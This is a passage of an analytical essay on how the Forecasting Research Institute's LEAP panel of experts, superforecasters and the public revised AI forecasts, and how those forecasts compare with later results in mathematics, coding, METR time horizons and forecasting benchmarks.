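Few people could reproduce six probabilities they had entered nine months earlier, even if their views had stayed the same. The shares of people whose forecasts rose and fell imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. Even if nobody's beliefs had changed, random errors of about 0.6 levels in each answer would produce that much variation. Many of the 26% who moved by more than a level may therefore not have changed their minds.

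Random errors mostly cancel out in a large group, so they are a poor explanation for a change in the average. FRI doesn't publish margins of error, but the standard deviation of 0.9 allows a rough estimate if we assume that 210 of the 264 matched respondents were experts and 54 were superforecasters.

| | Estimate | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rise among experts | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| Rise among superforecasters | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
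| Difference between the two rises | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.46 |

Both groups probably raised their forecasts, although any weighting would widen the experts' range. The evidence that superforecasters raised theirs more than experts did is much weaker, because there were so few superforecasters that the gap between the two groups could have halved by chance.

Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation for the experts' rise. People who picked levels at random would average 7.5, the midpoint of the scale. Growing carelessness should therefore have lowered the experts' average from 7.86 toward 7.5, but it rose. The public's small rise, from 7.18 to 7.25, is consistent with growing carelessness.

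A related problem is regression toward the mean. Some people gave very high or very low forecasts in Wave 1 partly by accident, and they would tend to give less extreme ones the next time. This could account for many of the large individual changes in both directions, but it wouldn't raise the average of a whole group. It also doesn't explain why superforecasters moved toward the experts, because FRI didn't choose them for having given low answers in Wave 1.

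### Drop-out and the effect of taking part

Drop-out can't have produced the rise among matched respondents, because FRI compared the same people at both dates. But those who stayed may differ from those who left. Perhaps people who follow AI closely are more likely both to keep answering and to revise their views. If a third of the experts had left and none of those who left had changed their minds, the average rise among all the original experts would have been about 0.13 instead of 0.20.

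The surveys may also have influenced the people who stayed in the panel. Wave 8 asked about AGI and what could enable or block it, which might have led panelists to think about larger changes. Background data in earlier waves could have had a similar effect. But the average among members of the public in the same panel rose by only 0.07. If the surveys affected everyone equally, they would explain only about a third of the experts' rise.

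Experts may respond more strongly to such material than the public does. FRI could check by asking newly recruited experts the same question at the same time as the panel. If the new experts' answers resembled the panel's Wave 1 answers, that would suggest that taking part in the panel was an important cause of the change.

### Learning from each other

FRI published the Wave 1 results in November 2025, more than five months before Wave 8 opened. Murphy and colleagues wanted panelists to be able to compare their forecasts with other people's. A superforecaster who saw that AI specialists expected a larger impact might reasonably have moved their own forecast closer to the specialists' without learning anything new about AI.

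If that were the main cause, forecasts should have moved toward the published averages. The superforecasters' forecasts did, rising to 7.89, almost exactly where the matched experts had started, so deference to the experts could explain nearly all of the rise. The public's forecasts started further away and hardly moved, but perhaps few members of the public read the results.

The experts' rise is harder to explain by copying, because they already had the highest average of the three groups and copying the others would have lowered it. Experts could still have copied each other, which would fit their growing preference for Level 8, the level they already gave the highest probability. But that would lower optimists' forecasts as well as raise skeptics', so the average would rise only if skeptics moved toward optimists more often than the reverse.

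Comparing the spread of individual answers in the two waves would help to settle this, and FRI has the data to do it. The spread should have narrowed if panelists converged on the group's view, but it could have stayed as wide as before if they all responded to the same news in much the same way. An experiment in which half the panel saw the earlier results before answering, and the other half afterwards, would be better still.

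### Learning from events

The most natural explanation for the rise in the experts' forecasts is that they were responding to new evidence. AI improved quickly during those nine months. Noise and regression toward the mean shouldn't shift a group's average, and copying the other groups would have lowered it. But this explanation rests partly on ruling out others, and it doesn't fully fit the differences between groups. The public had expected the least from AI, so events should have surprised them most, yet their forecasts changed least. They may have followed the news less closely, or doubted that it would affect society.

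One forecaster, Todd, joined the panel in August 2025. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but it was unclear whether this would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025, Todd had concluded that the faster trend was continuing.

Todd also corrected a mistake about how benchmark scores rise. These scores often follow a curve on which going from 10% to 20% is about as big a step as going from 2% to 4%, but Todd had been treating the first step as much bigger. The conclusion about the trend came from new evidence and this correction came from better reasoning, but both would raise a forecast. Todd was writing about benchmarks and other near-term measures, however, and doesn't say how the answer to the Richter question changed.

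A stronger test of whether panelists were learning from events would check whether those whose forecasts for the end of 2025 were furthest below the actual results raised their 2040 forecasts most. FRI could also compare the reasons each panelist gave in the two waves, to see whether those who raised their forecasts cited anything that had happened in between. It plans to show panelists how accurate their past forecasts were and study how they respond. Giving this feedback to a random half of the panel first would show whether it changes their forecasts.

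### Was the change too small?

How far a forecast should move depends on how surprising the evidence is and how much it bears on the question. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, puts this in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the forecast event were going to happen than if it weren't. The chance experts gave Level 9 or above rose from 32% to 35%, or from odds of 0.47 to 0.54, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.14. For Level 8 or above, the rise from 63% to 70% implies a ratio of about 1.37. A ratio of 2 would have raised the chance of Level 9 or above from 32% to 48%. These figures are rough because they treat the average expert as one person and include people who answered only one wave.

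A ratio close to 1 is reasonable if experts had already expected rapid improvement, since expected news shouldn't change their forecasts. It is also reasonable if the news was mostly about what AI can do. Someone who doubts hospitals and governments will change quickly could be amazed by an AI system's mathematics and still not expect another Industrial Revolution by 2040.

Experts may still have been underestimating AI as they revised their forecasts, which would mean they revised too little. In the same wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would handle software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A new model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. This is evidence that experts were too cautious about coding, but it is much weaker evidence about AI's effect on society.

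Probability theory provides a rough yardstick. If a forecaster starts with a probability *p*, uses evidence correctly and eventually learns the answer, the squares of all their changes along the way should add up, on average, to

*p*(1 − *p*).

For a starting probability of 32%, the total is about 0.22. The nine months between the waves were about 5% of the time until the end of 2040. If evidence arrived at a steady rate, that period should account for about 0.011 of the total. This corresponds to a typical move of about ten percentage points, whereas the average expert moved by three.

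That doesn't show that experts updated too slowly. Ten points is the typical size of a move, and moves would be smaller in many periods. Individuals could also have moved by ten points in opposite directions, leaving the average almost unchanged. The most informative evidence about AI's place in history may not arrive until the 2030s.

A series of changes would reveal more than the size of one change. A forecaster who expects to raise their forecast next year should raise it now, so good forecasts shouldn't drift steadily in one direction. If the experts' average rose from 8.06 to 8.26 in 2027 and 8.46 in 2028, that would start to suggest they were reacting too slowly each time. A fall back to 7.9 would suggest that the 2026 rise was an overreaction, or that disappointing news had arrived since.

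FRI will learn more from repeating questions that it can settle soon. Suppose a group first forecasts that AI will assist 8% of work hours in 2027, later revises this to 10%, and the answer turns out to be 16%. The revision moved the forecast in the right direction, but only a quarter of the way to the answer. If revisions fell short like this on many unrelated questions, the panel would be too slow to change its mind, and if they often went too far, it would be too quick.

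The questions would have to be unrelated because a single surprise can change everyone's forecasts at once. Hundreds of people making the same revision are therefore closer to one test than to hundreds. If FRI repeated only the Richter question each spring, it would have three changes by mid-2028. Even if rises and falls were equally likely, all three would be rises one time in eight.

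## How the forecasts compare with what has happened

Few of LEAP's questions have come due, and FRI does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel. Most of the forecasts are for the end of 2027 or later. Some results are clear early, though, because later events can't lower a record test score or undo a proof. By December 2026, AI had outpaced several of the median expert's forecasts in coding and mathematics. There is much less evidence about how quickly people and companies are adopting it.

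### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has already scored an earlier group of forecasters, the 169 subject specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the specialists and the superforecasters each assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

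| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

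Both groups thought these results unlikely, superforecasters even more so. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters were presumably more accurate on some other subjects, and climate technology seems to have been one of them. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

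In both fields, superforecasters expected less progress than specialists did. This made their forecasts less accurate where progress was fast and more accurate where it was slow, so their accuracy on other subjects is a poor guide to whether they will be right about AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that never happened. Each group's median was more accurate than its typical member by about one standard deviation, but neither median clearly beat the trend rule. LEAP's headline figures are also medians, so it is fair to compare them with a simple trend line.

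### FrontierMath

In Wave 1, FRI asked for forecasts of the highest accuracy any AI model would achieve on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Tier 1 problems suit a very strong undergraduate, while Tier 3 problems require a specialist. The question excluded Tier 4, the research-level problems. The best score at the time was 19%.

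| Median forecast | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

Murphy and colleagues report that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. About 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030.

Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29% in August 2025, which was still the record when FRI published its results that November, with seven weeks of the year left. That was two points below the experts' forecast and two points above the public's. But a record from 2025 is a poor guide to what AI can do now. An AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and systems that can do that should be able to solve most problems written for doctoral students. The median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, which was probably several years too late.

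FRI may still have trouble showing this, because many of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all four tiers. Epoch released a corrected set on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), this set addresses errors in 42% of problems.

FRI had planned for changes to the test. If Epoch does more than add Tier 4 problems, FRI will pay Epoch or a contractor to test leading models on the original problems from April 2025. If that is impossible, FRI will settle the question with help from at least three outside experts.

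Testing on the original problems could lead FRI to record a forecast that was far too cautious about AI as slightly too optimistic. If a third of those problems have a wrong answer on file, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only about 67%. It could reach the experts' 75% only by matching some of the wrong answers. The same model might score close to 100% on the corrected set. Keeping the original problems would usually be sensible, since it stops Epoch from making the test easier or harder after people have forecast.

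### Two tests of programming

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on difficult programming problems. In Wave 4, which closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best accuracy on the benchmark's hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early. New problems keep replacing old ones, so later scores may be lower, but FRI says the final answer to the forecasting question will be at least 33%.

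The jump amounts to only a few problems, because the set contained just 15, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems.

With only 15 problems, luck matters a great deal. A model that solves five of them could have a true success rate from about 15% to 58% (95% confidence interval). FRI's question also counts only the best model's result, so luck tends to push the answer up. If ten models could each solve a fifth of such problems on average, and their luck was independent, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is about 83%. Experts who forecast the score of a typical good model, forgetting that FRI would take the maximum, would have answered too low even if they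 were right about the models' abilities.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete various software tasks. It then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, called the model's 80% time horizon. In Wave 8, FRI asked what the longest horizon would be at the end of 2026, and when a model's horizon would first reach eight hours.

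| Median forecast | End of 2026 | Date of eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 93 months |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. With more than seven months left in the year, that result was already above the public's year-end forecast. It was 18 minutes below the experts' forecast and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

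The typical expert expected rapid growth until December and then, oddly, a sharp slowdown, as the last column of the table shows. The column assumes that each date means the end of the year. To get from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. To get from there to eight hours by the end of 2030, it would need to double only every 39 months.

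Some slowdown is reasonable to expect, because small mistakes add up over a long task, making 80% reliability harder to achieve, and METR may run short of tasks long enough to measure longer horizons. But the forecast slowdown begins just after the nearest forecast date, which looks more like habitual caution about distant dates than a view about AI. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from its May level, it would reach eight hours around the end of February 2027.

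### The Millennium Prize question

The most famous result relevant to LEAP's forecasts is also the hardest to score. It bears on a Wave 2 question in which FRI asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert answered 10%, 20% and 60%. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answer for 2030, at 20.5%. Experts disagreed widely about 2030. According to LEAP, a quarter of them gave a chance of at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

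In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, before writing a conventional paper.

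This appears to be an event that the median expert gave a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Whether FRI will count it depends on the exact wording of the forecasting question.

#### Do the criteria require a prize?

The question resolves to "yes" if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the problems, credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. FRI will ask five mathematicians who specialize in the field whether the help was substantial. Most of them must agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. If Clay reports neither, the answer is "no."

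The Riemann proof should easily meet the requirement for AI's contribution, since Alpöge credits Claude and no person could write 250,000 pages of proof in a few months. The Clay Institute's requirement is harder to meet. On December 6, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reported that the institute was withholding its $1 million for now. Clay's rules require more than a computer's check. Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance.

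But FRI asks only whether the Clay Mathematics Institute has credibly reported a solution, and its criteria don't mention the prize. Clay's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) govern who receives the $1 million. On a plain reading of FRI's criteria, a statement from Clay that the proof is correct would be enough, even if the money came years later. Clay has already come close to such a statement by describing the proof as historic.

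Many panelists read the question more strictly. The superforecaster Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that "solved" meant that Clay had declared the problem solved. He took this to require publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Because of the wait, he put the chance for 2027 at 2%. On his reading, a paper would have to appear by the end of 2028 for the 2030 forecast to come true. In the only precedent, the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between the proof's publication and the award. The Navier–Stokes solution gives AI a second chance to meet the deadline.

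The table shows how much the average Brier score over the three dates depends on this. Lower scores are better. Mayland's forecasts were 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

| How FRI settles the question | Median expert | Mayland | Someone who always says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for all three dates | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| No for 2027, yes for 2030 and 2040 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| No for 2027 and 2030, yes for 2040 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

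For 2030, experts and superforecasters both score 0.63 if the answer is yes and 0.04 if it is no. Mayland's 2% for 2027 would score a nearly perfect 0.0004 under his own reading and a very poor 0.96 under the plain reading. The mathematics is the same in every row, so these scores will partly measure how well forecasters guessed what FRI and Clay would do.

#### Which reasons held up

The panelists' written reasons are more revealing than the scores, because some low forecasts rested on the two-year rule and others on doubts about AI. Events have not yet contradicted the first group, but the second group was wrong. Some of its members thought systems built like today's could never supply the necessary creativity. One expert cited a remark by Clay's president in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems, but AI helped to solve two of them within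 the next 17 months.

Forecasters with high estimates had argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers, and that modest improvements would be enough if models worked with tools such as Lean and with human mathematicians. Alpöge and Claude worked in much this way. According to LEAP, many of these forecasters had also relied on Demis Hassabis's January 2025 prediction that a solution might be a year and a half away. Press reports later identified the problem he meant as Navier–Stokes. His date was only a couple of months early, but OpenAI announced its solution first.

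Even forecasters making predictions a few months beforehand did not expect this. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. That forecast counts less against the forecasters because only 17 people had contributed to it. The question also requires AI to work independently, so a proof guided by a mathematician probably wouldn't qualify.

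### When AI would match the superforecasters

In Wave 5, FRI asked when AI would beat the superforecasters at forecasting, as measured by ForecastBench. For this benchmark, FRI gives AI systems a set of 500 yes-or-no questions about future events every two weeks, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. FRI generates half of the questions automatically from data on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict, and takes the other half from prediction platforms.

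In October 2025 the best AI system had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. AI's scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to those scores and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

The panel expected AI to take longer to win. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public. In its blog post on the results, FRI called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment objected that the post omitted the full report's account of respondents' doubts, including the view that the test favored AI.

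This complaint about the summary was fair, because someone who expects a machine to win an uneven contest isn't necessarily enthusiastic about the machine. But the complaint doesn't change the dates, and superforecasters did give the earliest ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. It pointed out at the time that superforecasters still led the overall ranking, and that on questions from prediction platforms the nearest AI system's error was almost 50% larger than theirs.

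That lead had largely disappeared by July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction platforms, which call for more judgment. Cassi's *p*-value for the overall comparison was 0.41, so a gap as large as the one observed would not be unusual if the two were equally good. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had *p*-values of about 0.15. As with LEAP's own groups, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Even if the AI systems did match the superforecasters, that would not mean they had beaten them, so this finding alone does not settle the Wave 5 question.

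Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI was comparing constantly improving machines with people who had last taken part in 2024. FRI acknowledged that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

The other objection concerns the questions from prediction platforms, where entrants can see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared each entrant with the price it had been given. Of the entrants with enough data, 442 had done worse than the price by August 11, and none had reliably done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5 was copying the price, as its typical answer was within half a percentage point of it. On these questions, parity may mean that two good forecasters each add very little to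 the information already in the market price.

Contests with live human opponents avoid the first problem. In a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, professional forecasters beat a team of AI forecasters by 1.25 points per question, a margin that was not statistically significant. They had won by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. On August 22, 2026, with Metaculus's Summer Cup still running, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, according to de Neufville. He works with a company that makes such agents, but he is cautious about the result and compares it to an exhibition match.

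None of these comparisons is decisive, but they have different weaknesses and all indicate that by mid-2026 the best AI systems were close to the best human forecasters on questions of this type. The straight-line projection from October 2025 gave a better idea of the timing than any of the three groups' medians. Simple trends had also been competitive in the 2022 tournament. Panelists could have looked up the projection, since FRI published it about four months before the Wave 5 results.

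### Forecasts of AI's use

Of the forecasts of AI use covered here, only the one about work hours has reached its date, and it is almost useless as a test because FRI showed the experts a mistaken baseline of 2%. The median forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 was very probably too low, but an expert who correctly expected AI use to double would also have answered 4% by starting from FRI's figure.

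The experts were too cautious about several of AI's abilities, but nobody can say yet whether they were also too cautious about its use. Better tests will come from FRI's forecasts of electricity use and work hours for the end of 2027, and from its first forecasts of driverless taxis, which it will settle with data up to January 1, 2028.

### What a few surprises can prove

The surprises in mathematics and coding are partly related, because developers can train AI for both on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers. One improvement in that kind of training can raise scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks, and also help with a Millennium Prize Problem.

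Statisticians have a simple formula for how much related evidence is worth. If *n* results have a correlation of *r* with each other, their average is about as informative as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent results. With four results and a correlation of 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration, that comes to 1.4. Four misses in the same direction would then be little more telling than one.

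How strongly the four AI results in the 2022 tournament favor the specialists over the superforecasters depends on whether the results were independent. For each result, the specialists' probability divided by the superforecasters' measures how strongly it favors the specialists. These ratios range from 2.2 to 3.7. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favor. If all four results came from a single cause, the odds would be perhaps 3 to 1. Odds of 65 to 1 would nearly settle which group understood AI better, but 3 to 1 would be only weak evidence.

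Experts and superforecasters probably lean toward caution when they forecast AI's performance on problems with checkable answers. Their forecasts were too low in 2022. They were too low again in late 2025 on LiveCodeBench Pro, when forecasters could have known about the earlier errors, and the best forecasters gave a 5% chance to a solution to a Millennium Prize problem a few months before it happened. Misses at different times are stronger evidence of caution than several at once, because one unexpected advance can explain a single round of low forecasts, but good forecasters should have adjusted for it by the next round. Alexander calls AI an anomaly, a field in which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, though he adds that some experts see no problem to explain.

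Forecasters can underestimate AI's progress without underestimating its effects on society. The 2022 tournament whose forecasts for AI were far too low also overestimated carbon capture, by a factor of 32 among superforecasters and 60 among specialists. Carbon capture needs expensive plants, permits and paying customers. Many of LEAP's questions about AI's use depend on similar things, such as fleets of driverless cars or new power lines, and forecasters could be too optimistic about those even if AI itself improves faster than they expect.

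For example, the median expert expected AI to assist 8% of work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030, growth of about 31% a year. Suppose AI's abilities are arriving two years earlier than experts thought. If ability alone determined how much people use AI at work, the 2030 figure would be the one this growth rate implies for 2032, about 31% of hours. If training, company rules and habit determined it instead, the figure would stay near 18%. Even 31% is only just above the middle half of experts' forecasts, which ran from 9% to 30%.

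Faster progress in coding may show up first in employment. Murphy and colleagues explain in their appendix that FRI's index of white-collar jobs counts only six occupations: financial managers, human resources specialists, architects, lawyers, public relations specialists and software developers. Developers held about 1.65 million of the 4.53 million jobs in May 2024, or 37%. The median expert expected the index to grow by 2% by the end of 2030. If companies employed a tenth fewer developers and the other five occupations didn't change, the index would fall by almost 4%, which is as low as the forecasts of the most pessimistic quarter of experts. FRI's first date for that question is January 1, 2028.
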